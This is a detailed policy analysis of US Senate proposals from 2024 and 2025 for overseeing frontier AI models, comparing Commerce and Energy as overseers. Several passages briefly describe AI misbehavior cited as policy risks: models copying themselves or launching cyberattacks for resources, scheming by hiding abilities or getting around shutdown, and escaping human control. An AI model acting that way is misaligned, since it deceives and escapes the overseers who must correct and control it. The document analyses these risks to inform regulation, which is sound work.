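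The senators wrote only that the Department of Commerce could use NIST and BIS. The two agencies' existing work fits the framework fairly well. NIST could write the tests and the cybersecurity standards, while BIS, which already licenses exports, could issue the licenses and supervise the customer checks. Commerce also received developers' reports under Biden's order, which was still in force. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, objected that Commerce and NIST were not set up for oversight and would need new powers from Congress. He was right about NIST, but BIS has long enforced licenses, and any of the four candidates would have needed a new law. The senators did not mention Commerce's AI Safety Institute, although its job was to test models.

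The senators made a fuller case for the Department of Energy, citing its expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories, and its long experience with classified information and national security. These are good reasons to let the department test models, but weaker reasons to let it run a licensing system. The senators cited no enforcement experience, such as investigating a company that had sold a model to customers it had not vetted. Even in the civilian nuclear industry, a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses reactor operators.

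The argument for a new agency was that frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction. A general-purpose model could help with all four kinds of weapon, while most agencies deal with one or two, but this is an equally good argument for an interagency body. Congress could also solve the problem by widening the jurisdiction of Commerce or Energy. The risks were not new to the government either. Other agencies already had experts on biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security, and the senators expected them to lend those experts to the overseer.

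Reese called a new agency an extreme step because, he said, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would need its approval before they could use AI. The framework may not require this, since it requires licenses for releasing models and does not mention the government's own use of them. Reese preferred an office in Homeland Security that works against weapons of mass destruction. That office would suit three of the four risks, but cyberattacks are outside its field. The senators left Homeland Security off their list, although Romney had brought it up in September.

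Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to have skilled AI scientists and engineers alongside the experts on loan. They did not propose a budget for hiring them. Such people might have been hard to find at any salary, since Narayanan and colleagues warn of a worsening national shortage of scientific and technical talent. The senators also did not discuss independence. The president appoints the secretaries of Commerce and Energy and can dismiss them, so a White House that wanted a model released quickly could pressure either one. Congress could try to give a new agency more distance from the president, but the senators did not propose this, and their framework does not include the conflict-of-interest rules that Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted.

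### How others responded

Narayanan and colleagues compared the senators' framework with four other proposals: OpenAI's own approach to frontier risks, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They found the framework much shorter and less specific than the rest. It did not specify consequences for developers or computing providers that broke its rules. This omission makes the four candidate agencies harder to compare, because an overseer that imposes large fines needs investigators and lawyers, while one that can only withhold the next license may need fewer.

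The two proposals from lawmakers, this framework and SB 1047, both relied on a compute threshold, checks on customers and reports from computing providers. Narayanan and colleagues note that such reports are easier to introduce than a license, which requires the government to designate an overseer. Congress could have started with the reports and argued about the license later, though it would still have needed an office to receive the reports.

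The senators asked experts, industry and the public for comments by May 17, 2024, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. On the last day, the medical imaging division of AdvaMed (2024), a trade association for medical device makers, wrote in support of the framework. It liked the limit to frontier models and asked the senators to keep those models clearly separate from the AI in medical equipment. Supporting the framework carried little risk for its members, since it would not have covered their products. They might have liked the Blumenthal-Hawley framework less, because it also covered models for high-risk situations.

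MIRI wrote the same day that the framework covered too few risks. The framework addressed people misusing a model, but a model might also act against its developer's wishes, for example by launching a cyberattack to get more resources or by copying itself to another computer. This could happen during training or internal use, before the company needed a license. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before release, and for outside audits of both safety and security. These changes would also have affected the choice of agency. Weapons experts can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous, but testing whether it would try to escape requires AI researchers, and Energy's knowledge of nuclear secrets would help little.

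Neither organization recommended an agency, and neither did the working group the senators had written to. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the working group's May 2024 road map largely avoided the most extreme risks and left legislation to the usual committees. In June, Romney said a law was unlikely that year because Congress moved "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. The senators kept working on a bill. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, Moran said they had received feedback from the tech industry, government and others, and by December they had chosen Commerce.

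## How would the Commerce office in the December 2024 bill have worked?

The Romney group introduced its bill on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with the power to prohibit the release of a frontier model. The congressional term had only two weeks left, and the bill's entry in the tracker run by FYI, a science policy news service, lists no action after the introduction (*Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*).

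### The office and its staff

The Commerce secretary would have had 180 days to set up the office. An Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, equal in rank to the head of BIS, would have run it. The president would have nominated someone with experience and expertise in national security, and the Senate would have had to confirm the nominee. The under secretary would not have needed a background in AI, but the staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The under secretary could have added other fields, such as chemistry, which the bill did not list even though the office was to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

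Eight agencies would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. They were the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, plus the NNSA, the National Security Agency, BIS, NIST, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The president could have added other agencies. The eight would have brought a narrower range of outside views than eight independent agencies, because the NNSA is part of Energy, CISA is part of Homeland Security, and BIS and NIST are part of Commerce itself.

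To help the office compete for AI researchers, the bill would have let the under secretary hire up to 50 people outside the civil service rules and set their pay. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) describes them as a team of 50 technical experts who would review models. But 50 was the maximum number of these special hires, and the office could also have hired other staff in the usual way.

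The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending law. The senators did not specify how many years the money was for. If 50 special hires each cost $400,000 a year in pay and benefits, they alone would use up the $50 million in two and a half years.

The schedule was also tight. Most of the office's rules would have been due one year after the bill became law. If the secretary had taken the full 180 days to open the office, the staff would have had about six months to write standards for customer checks and red-teaming, design a safety test and its scoring guide, and issue regulations.

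According to the sponsors' press release, issued by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the bill covered only models that nobody had developed yet. That was true as far as anyone knew, but Grok-3 crossed the compute threshold two months later. Even if the bill had become law the day the senators introduced it, the safety test would not have been due until December 2025. By then at least three models over the threshold were on the market, and the bill had no procedure for reviewing models already released.

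### Duties before release

The senators kept the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and made small changes to its other conditions for a covered model. At least every two years, the Commerce secretary would recommend any changes to this definition, based on what models could do. Only Congress could make those changes, although MIRI had asked for a regulator that could adjust the threshold quickly.

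The senators added a further condition, that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". This would cover foreign developers that served American customers. But an unreleased model is not accessible to users, so on a literal reading the duties before release would apply to no model. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it would make the whole review pointless.

If our example company owned a data center capable of 10^20 operations per second, it would have to report the center's location and owner. Biden's order had also required companies to report such clusters' computing power. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to check foreign customers, recording who they were, who really owned them and where they meant to use the product. They would also have to report customers who might threaten national security. The bill treated any company organized under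 American law as American, so a foreign firm could probably have avoided the check by buying through a subsidiary in Delaware.

Developers would have to follow two sets of standards and report how they did so. The new office would write the first, on red-teaming and similar techniques during a model's development, in coordination with NIST, CISA and the Department of Energy. CISA would lead the writing of the second, on protecting model weights. NIST could use Commerce's AI Safety Institute to give advice and technical help to developers and the new office, but would not have to.

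Some of these duties would fall on small companies. The bill's definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, which means training it further, usually for a particular purpose. If our example company published its model's weights, a startup that fine-tuned the model for law firms would count as a frontier developer. The startup would have to follow both sets of standards, test its version, and notify the office before selling it. The senators also wrote in the bill that new requirements should not keep newcomers out of the industry.

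### The take-home test

The office would design one evaluation for all covered models. A company that wanted to release a model would run the evaluation itself and send in the results. The press release called this a take-home test.

The test had to measure how much a model increased the danger above a "baseline risk". The bill defined the baseline as a person's ability to create one of the five kinds of threat without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose 10 out of 100 volunteers could work out a key step in making a toxin using textbooks and a search engine, and 30 out of 100 could do it with our example model. The model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Officials would have used the scoring guide to judge whether the company's safeguards were sufficient.

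The result would depend heavily on who the volunteers were. Trained chemists might manage the step without a model, so the test would show little increase, but the same model might help beginners a lot. The senators did not specify what kind of person they meant, and left the under secretary to set the baseline.

The baseline could also rise over time, because someone without a covered frontier model could still use a smaller one, and smaller models keep improving. A new frontier model could then pass more easily without being any safer. This makes some sense, because blocking a model achieves little if people can get the same help from another one. But a company could not make that argument about a competitor's model above the threshold, since the baseline excluded all covered models, including those already on sale.

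The greater weakness was that the company would test its own model. MIRI had asked for outside audits in April's framework because it did not want AI labs to evaluate themselves. It also said that researchers do not yet know how to measure whether they have found everything a model can do. A company that tried only a few ways of getting dangerous answers might therefore report a reassuring result and believe it. The bill partly addressed this by letting the under secretary demand any additional materials needed for a review. These might include records of the tests, but the bill did not make clear whether they could also include access to the model, and it did not explicitly let the office run its own tests.

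MIRI had mainly asked for tests of whether a model might act against its developer's wishes, but the senators ruled these out. The under secretary could not require the evaluation to cover any risks beyond the five on the list. Officials might have counted a model that launched a cyberattack on its own as a cyber risk, but a model that deceived its operators would have been harder to fit into the list. The review would also have come too late for some of the dangers MIRI had in mind, because a company could use a model internally for as long as it liked without notifying the office.

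### The example model under review

Suppose our example company has trained its model and run the test. It sends the results to the under secretary with a written notice that it wants to release the model. The under secretary may then start a review but doesn't have to. Without a review, the office cannot stop the release.

In a review, officials would assess the test results, decide whether the company had done enough to guard against the five risks, and check that it had followed the office's other rules. The under secretary would consult the eight agencies as appropriate. The review would have to finish within 90 days of the under secretary accepting the notice, but the bill set no deadline for accepting it, so a slow office could delay the start.

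The under secretary would then have five days to tell the company the result. A prohibition on release would be valid only if the company received notice of it within those five days. The under secretary would also have to explain the decision. The senators did not specify what would happen if the review ran over 90 days.

The company could then strengthen its safeguards and ask for another review. The office would have to give this request priority and finish within 90 days of receiving it, with five more days to notify the company. If the answer was still no, the company could appeal to the Commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The two reviews and the appeal could take up to 280 days, not counting the company's own work. If the company skipped the second review and appealed at once, the maximum would be 185 days. By comparison, CFIUS's published timetable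 allows 105 days for a foreign investment that goes all the way to the president.

The appeal would go to the secretary of commerce, the under secretary's boss, who could overrule the office's experts without meeting any particular standard of evidence. A secretary who thought prohibiting a release would help China could allow it for that reason. The bill did not mention an appeal to the courts, although companies can usually challenge an agency's final decision there.

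The bill gave the office no way to recall a model that passed review and later turned out to be dangerous. A review could start only after a company gave notice that it wanted to release a model, or after a request for a second review.

### Penalties

The under secretary would have had to fine anyone who broke the act or its regulations, up to $1 million a day. The fines would have applied to data center owners and cloud providers as well as developers. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also have asked a federal court to enforce the act, for example by ordering a company to stop.

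The prison sentence had a gap that the senators may not have noticed. It applied only to releasing a model the office had prohibited, and the office could prohibit a model only after a review, which could not happen until the company sent a notice. An executive who released a model without sending a notice would be breaking the law but would not face the criminal penalty. The company would face a court order and fines of at most $365 million a year.

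### Could the company release its model during the review?

The bill would have required the company to test the model and notify the office before releasing it, and would have barred the release of any model that the under secretary had prohibited. But the bill set no minimum time between the notice and the release. Under the bill's text alone, our example company could have sent its notice in the morning and released the model that afternoon.

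The bill sets a 90-day deadline for officials but does not require developers to hold their models back during that time. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, and the press release also mentions such a window.

The Commerce secretary could have fixed this by requiring notice at least 95 days before release, since the bill let the secretary set timelines for the developers' duties by regulation. The sponsors may have assumed that the secretary would do so. But the bill did not require such a rule, and a later secretary could have repealed it. A company that broke the rule would have faced fines but not prison. At the maximum rate, releasing a model 95 days early would have cost $95 million, which a large developer might be willing to pay to get ahead of a rival.

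The omission matters most for open models. If our example company had published its model's weights, people would already have copies, and a prohibition issued after launch would achieve very little. If the company offered the model only through its own website, the prohibition could still force it to stop selling access, at least if courts treated each sale as a new release.

### Where was the presumption of approval?

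The word "presumption" does not appear in the bill, although according to the press release the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". The same promise appears in the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), and FedScoop and the Center for AI Policy repeated it.

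The senators may have meant the procedure as a whole. The under secretary did not have to review a model, and did not have to prohibit it even if the review found serious risks. The office's power was a veto, because the company could go ahead if the office did nothing.

A presumption of approval usually means that officials start from the assumption that they will say yes, and need good reasons to say no. The bill had no such rule for models under review. The under secretary would decide whether the company had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and the senators did not specify who had to prove what. A cautious under secretary could have prohibited a model because the company's evidence was too weak.

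### What changed from the framework

The bill replaced the framework's license with a power to prohibit. It also dropped the tiers, so the under secretary could either prohibit our example model or allow it. The company could still propose a narrower release when it asked for a second review, but the bill gave the office no way to approve a model conditionally and enforce the conditions.

A developer would have had to file a notice even for a narrow release, because the bill counted any access outside the developer's custody as deployment. On a strict reading, this included giving the model to an outside laboratory for safety testing, so a developer might have had to file before independent testers could examine its model.

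The senators also dropped the duty to notify the overseer before a training run. The office might still have learned of a run from developers' reports on how they followed the standards, because the bill counted anyone preparing to train a covered model as a developer. But no deadline tied those reports to the start of training. Cloud providers would also no longer have had to report heavy use by American customers, so the office would have lost its independent check on developers that did not report a run.

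Most of these changes made the proposal easier on companies. The penalties went the other way, since the framework had not proposed any.

The bill combined several of the four options from April. It would have created a new office inside Commerce that borrowed staff and advice from other departments. The press release described the office's reviews as similar to those of CFIUS. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, attributed the comparison to the bill, which does not mention CFIUS.

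Both procedures include a notice, a fixed period for review and the involvement of several agencies, but they differ in who makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* explains that the president may suspend or block an investment if no other laws apply and there is "credible evidence" of a threat. Under the senators' bill, a single Commerce official, the under secretary, could prohibit a model without either of those conditions. The other agencies had no vote, so if Energy objected to a model and Commerce did not, Energy could only try to persuade the under secretary. The under secretary also decided which agencies to bring into a review, and could leave Energy out.

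### Why Commerce?

The sponsors never published a full explanation for choosing Commerce. The April framework had only mentioned NIST and BIS. The December press releases describe the office and quote the senators, but do not compare Commerce with Energy, an interagency committee or an independent agency. Senator Jack Reed came closest to giving a reason when he said that the office within Commerce would ensure that the country "keeps pace with technology and responsibly supports innovation, opportunity, and discovery".

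Reed's remark fits the department's role as a promoter of American industry. The bill's title refers to American dominance in AI, and the press release described the office's dual mission as protecting national security and keeping the American industry ahead of foreign adversaries. Commerce already does both kinds of work, since it promotes and restricts exports. The second half of that mission would have been harder to give to a weapons agency. However, an office responsible for keeping an industry ahead may be reluctant to prohibit that industry's best product.

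The bill only partly supports the framework's argument about NIST and BIS. NIST would have helped write the red-teaming and security standards, and BIS would have helped set up reporting and customer checks, which resemble its existing work. But neither would have made the decisions about models. Although BIS has licensing staff, the senators assigned the reviews to a new, separate office of equal rank. That office would have had help from NIST and BIS, but it would still have had to build its own review staff and develop its own test from scratch.

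### Supporters and critics

The Center for AI Policy thought the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". It liked that the bill combined a deadline for officials with heavy penalties for companies. It described both the prison terms and the fines as punishments for knowing violations, but only the prison terms required knowledge, so a company could be fined for overlooking a duty.

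Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill as the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks of AI. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote for the group that the bill would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The claim was too generous, because the bill addressed misalignment only where it led to one of the five listed risks. The office would also have studied new and unforeseen risks for Congress every two years, which could have included misalignment, but a study would not have let the office prohibit a model.

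In June 2024, before the senators wrote their bill, Roll Call reported that IBM was urging lawmakers to avoid licensing and federal oversight of advanced models. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they caused. He also argued that a large community of developers would find more dangers in an open model than a single company would find in its own product. That is a good argument against letting developers test their own models, though it could equally support MIRI's request for outside audits. The argument is weaker for a model that can help build a weapon, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

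Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the think tank Center for a New American Security, wrote that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. He was not commenting on the bill, but its sponsors also wanted the government to look at a model before its release.

Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming Trump administration. The Center for AI Policy later endorsed the bill and wrote that his retirement had somewhat overshadowed it.

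## Why did Hawley and Blumenthal choose the Department of Energy in 2025?

On September 29, 2025, nine months after the Romney group introduced its bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or S. 2938. It would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing frontier models. Neither the bill nor the senators' announcements explain why they chose Energy. The best clues are the work the bill would give the department and the reasons other senators had given for similar bills.

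The two senators had changed their approach since 2023, when their framework called for an independent body to license developers. S. 2938 would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy instead of getting a license, and Congress would use the results to decide on permanent rules.

### Which developers would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Romney group had added conditions about a model's abilities or intended use, but Hawley and Blumenthal use only the compute threshold. Their test is easier to apply, though it may not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before the bill was introduced.

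The energy secretary could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, including the president's signature, and S. 2938 does not provide a faster Senate procedure. This would stop a secretary from extending the law to thousands of small companies, or from exempting a favored large one. The process would also be slow. If a resolution took two years to pass, then at the rate MIRI had estimated, a capability that initially required 10^26 operations would require only an eighth as many by the time it passed.

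A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A startup that adapted our example company's model for law firms might count as a developer, depending on how much it changed the model. The bill does not define "substantially". It also does not exempt models already on the market, so it would apply immediately to the companies behind Grok-3, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4.

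### A longer list of harms

The program would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category much broader than the Romney group's five threats. It includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure such as the power grid, "scheming behavior", and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts.

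An AI system schemes when it deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding what it can do or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism. The Romney group's bill had largely excluded this behavior.

S. 2938 defines loss of control very broadly. The definition has seven parts, and a model needs to meet only one. Some parts describe serious failures, such as changing safety limits without authorization, but another covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that part includes a chatbot that writes 600 words after its operator has set a limit of 500. Such a broad definition would be a serious problem for developers in a law that banned these models, but S. 2938 uses it only to guide testers, who could concentrate on the serious cases.

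The weaponization clause is narrow because it depends on who uses the model. It names foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government. A man who wanted to poison his neighbors might not fit any of these categories, but the Romney group's bill would have covered the risk that a model could help him make the poison.

Jobs and civil liberties are the hardest items to test for. Red-teamers can find out whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, but they cannot test in the same way whether it will put bookkeepers out of work, because that depends on its price, how many employers buy it and which other models are for sale. The Department of Energy also has no special expertise in wages or civil rights. It was a more natural choice for the Romney group's list of weapons than for Hawley and Blumenthal's list.

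### The example model at the Department of Energy

Before releasing its model, our example company would have to join the program and hand over any materials the energy secretary requested and needed for it. These could include the model's code, training data, and weights, the software people use to access it, and details of its design and training. The Romney group had left unclear whether officials could access a model itself. Under S. 2938, the department could run the model on government computers and examine how it behaves once someone has removed its safety training.

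The department would also do the testing, whereas the Romney group's bill would have let companies run the required test themselves. The department's red team would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and its methods would have to be at least as good as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) it expected people to use. Some of the testing would be classified. Where feasible, the department would arrange independent outside assessments and blind evaluations.

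Suppose the red team gets usable help with a toxin from the model in 30 of 100 attempts and finds that the model hides one of its abilities from its operators. The department would send the company a formal report on these risks and develop recommendations for containing them. The company could ignore the recommendations and release the model unchanged.

The bill bars a developer from deploying a model if the developer does not take part or does not provide what the secretary asks for. A company that refused to hand over its training data could not legally release its model, even if the model did well in every test. The bill sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to refuse a model because of its test results.

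Several press reports misstated what the bill requires before a developer can deploy a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that developers would pay fines for operating without "government clearance". The bill contains no such criteria and requires no clearance. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that a developer would have to show that its product complied with the program, but the bill's requirements apply to the developer's conduct. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the condition correctly at first but later called it "pre-market approvals". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was more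 accurate, reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

The Department of Energy might still be able to delay a release. The senators did not define what counts as taking part, and they set no deadline for the tests, whereas the Romney group's bill gave officials 90 days for a review. A cautious secretary could argue that a company has not taken part until the last test is over, or could keep requesting more material. The company might reply that the program only has to "offer" testing, which does not suggest that the company must wait for the results. It would probably have to make that argument in court, because the bill has no appeal procedure within the department.

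A company that released its model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The Romney group had proposed the same sum as a maximum. MeriTalk correctly reported the new figure as a minimum, while Nextgov gave it as a flat rate. In Biometric Update's view, the penalty would deter even the largest companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business.

The minimum fine would be much harder on small companies than on large ones. A startup that counted as a developer and answered one of the secretary's requests three days late would owe at least $3 million, even if the mistake was innocent. The Romney group's bill would have allowed a smaller fine. S. 2938 has no prison sentences, however, and does not specify who would impose the fines.

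### A temporary program

The secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the program, and 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the program opened on the last permitted day, that would leave only 270 days to test models, learn from the results and write the plan. The secretary would then update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

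The senators did not explain what developers should do when no program exists. The ban on deployment has no separate start date, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law. A company that wanted to release a model in the first 90 days might have no program to join. The same problem could return after seven years, because the bill ends the program without expressly ending the developers' duties. A court would probably not punish a company for not joining a program that did not exist, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

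The bill authorizes no money, whereas the Romney group's bill authorized $50 million. The department would have to pay for its testers and their computers from its existing budget, or persuade Congress to provide more in a spending law. The bill allows the secretary to request additional funding in the plan.

The plan could also recommend moving the work out of the Department of Energy, so the choice of department is provisional. The bill would require the plan to suggest any changes that permanent oversight might need, such as a new office within an existing agency or a new agency. The plan would also recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. It could therefore revive the license that Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted in 2023, but Congress would have to pass another law to create it.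 Advising on where to put the program would be awkward for the secretary, since one option would take it away from the department.

The program would also develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence" if it seems likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work on its own for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed humans at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all these characteristics.

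The options would include "potential nationalization", which normally means government ownership of a company or an industry. Biometric Update called this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause. The clause orders a study but gives the government no power to take over anything. The senators did not specify whether the study should consider nationalizing a single model, the company that built it or the whole industry. These options differ greatly in cost and legal difficulty, so the department would have to decide which to work out in detail.

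### What the sponsors and supporters said about Energy

There is little public evidence of why Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025), Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market and said that the bill would put "a federal entity" on the lookout, but he did not explain why that entity should be the Department of Energy. The memo and bill description that Axios received contrast the bill with proposals for a "hands-off approach" and list the dangers that the program would track. The passages Axios quoted do not compare Energy with Commerce or with a new agency.

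A year later the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They argued in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is a reason for the government to test models, but it would support a testing program at Commerce just as much as one at the Department of Energy.

Two of the bill's supporters gave no reason for preferring the Department of Energy. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a serious attempt at transparency and accountability, and argued that Congress had to take oversight seriously if AI might surpass human intelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill for requiring developers to disclose information before release and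 for taking superintelligence seriously. Biometric Update did mention reasons for choosing the department, including its supercomputers and its experience with national security research.

The bill's text suggests a similar motive. Its opening section calls for a "secure" testing program, and the bill repeatedly mentions classified testing, which Energy's weapons laboratories already have the staff and buildings to handle. The choice also fits what the two senators said in 2023. Blumenthal had worried that an agency without scientific expertise would be no match for the companies, and Energy employs thousands of scientists. Hawley had warned that industries capture their regulators, and companies have less reason to try to capture a temporary program that cannot grant or refuse permission. These are inferences, and the senators may have had other reasons.

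### Earlier bills that gave Energy a role in testing

Other members of Congress had been more open about why they favored Energy. At a hearing in September 2023, Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate's energy committee, said that supercomputers and experience with huge data sets gave the department a "natural leadership" role in AI. *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he also wanted the government to build on Energy's existing projects instead of duplicating them at other agencies.

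Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk also made an argument about staffing. Private companies can pay AI experts far more than the government can. Contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, and Turk said the laboratories have more flexibility than they would if all their employees were federal civil servants (hearing transcript, Rev, 2023). The Romney group later addressed the same problem with special hires at Commerce.

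The clearest case for Energy came with the TEST AI Act, which Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sponsored in 2023. His office's one-page summary, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (2023), argued that Energy's laboratories gave it the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency, and that it was "the only agency" with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced systems. Luján wanted Energy to work with NIST, which had experience in managing AI risks, to set up testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. Some of the testbeds could be classified.

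Luján and James Risch, an Idaho Republican, introduced a new version in May 2025. It would create a pilot program in which NIST and the Department of Energy would develop standards for evaluating AI (Office of Senator Risch, 2025). Many of the act's supporters came from states with the department's national laboratories. Luján's state has two, Los Alamos and Sandia. Risch also had a laboratory in his state, as did cosponsors from Illinois and Tennessee. This local interest may help explain why they made their argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. It cannot explain Hawley and Blumenthal's choice, because neither Missouri nor Connecticut has one of the 17 laboratories.

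Manchin, by then an independent, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act in July 2024 with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. ExecutiveGov reported that it would require a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, alongside a large research effort. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* puts the funding at $2.4 billion a year for five years and lists the bill as defunct. Most of that money would have gone to purposes other than safety testing, such as building AI models for science, so it is a poor guide to what S. 2938 would cost.

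Manchin defended the bill at a hearing that September, saying it would have the laboratories verify the safety of new large language models (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). He thought it was common sense to use experts and facilities the country already had. He submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which design or make computers or chips and could expect to gain from more government computing.

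According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, Helena Fu, who directed Energy's office for critical and emerging technologies, told the committee that the department was the leading producer of classified and unclassified scientific data. Nimitz Tech's *Senate ENR Hearing 9-12-24* (2024), a newsletter's summary, reports that Fu said the NNSA was already evaluating AI models. In 2024 the department was presenting itself as a partner of Commerce, and it had an agreement to share its expertise with Commerce's AI Safety Institute.

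Hawley was on the committee and questioned the witnesses that day. According to the newsletter's summary, he asked about nuclear waste near Oak Ridge and St. Louis, and about American technology companies doing business in China. The summary includes no question from him about testing AI models, so the hearing offers little evidence that Manchin's argument persuaded him.

According to their sponsors, the earlier bills would have built up the government's ability to test AI without requiring any company to submit a model. S. 2938 would require companies to cooperate, but it would provide no money for the testing and leaves out the partnership with Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal do not mention NIST or CAISI, so our example company might send its model to Energy as required by law and to CAISI under a voluntary agreement. Energy could arrange to share the work, but the bill would not require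 it to.

### Objections

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical security, argued that the bill would create regulation in practice. Energy would have no formal power to regulate developers, but it could demand information, and companies that refused would pay heavy fines. Coyle was certain that this would turn into active regulation, especially since the bill does not forbid it. Coyle is right that the bill would regulate in practice, as the possible delays show. The claim that active regulation would follow is weaker, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and the lack of a ban does not provide it. The sponsors were also open about wanting permanent oversight, and they ask for a plan that includes licensing.

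Coyle also pointed out that the bill does not limit how the Energy Department may share what it receives, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and classified information, so someone who requested a company's weights could not expect to get them. But developers would have reason to want explicit limits on sharing among agencies. Training data is especially sensitive because two months earlier, the same two senators had introduced a bill to hold companies accountable for training AI on creators' work without permission.

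Theft would be more dangerous than a public records request. At the 2024 hearing, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, said that Energy and its laboratories had failed to take Chinese espionage seriously. He cited a report by Strider Technologies, a private company, that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Fu replied that the department screened foreign nationals and banned participation in foreign governments' talent recruitment programs. Barrasso was talking about research in general, but his concern matters more under a law that could give the department the weights of every leading American model. S. 2938 calls for secure testing but sets no security standard for storing the models.

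MIRI wanted the bill to cover more stages of a model's development and use, as it had with the Romney group's framework. It objected that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill covers somewhat more than MIRI's objection suggests. It counts a person who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and developers must answer the secretary's requests whether or not they are about to release anything. But the bill applies to systems that have already used more than 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether a company would have to answer while its model was still below that threshold. The secretary would also have to know about the training run to ask about it, and no one would have to report it.

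MIRI's other request was that the plan for permanent oversight explain how the United States could make sure that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, probably through agreements that each side could verify. The secretary could include this without a change to the bill. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have long worked on verifying arms control agreements, which would be another reason to give the department this work, though MIRI did not mention it.

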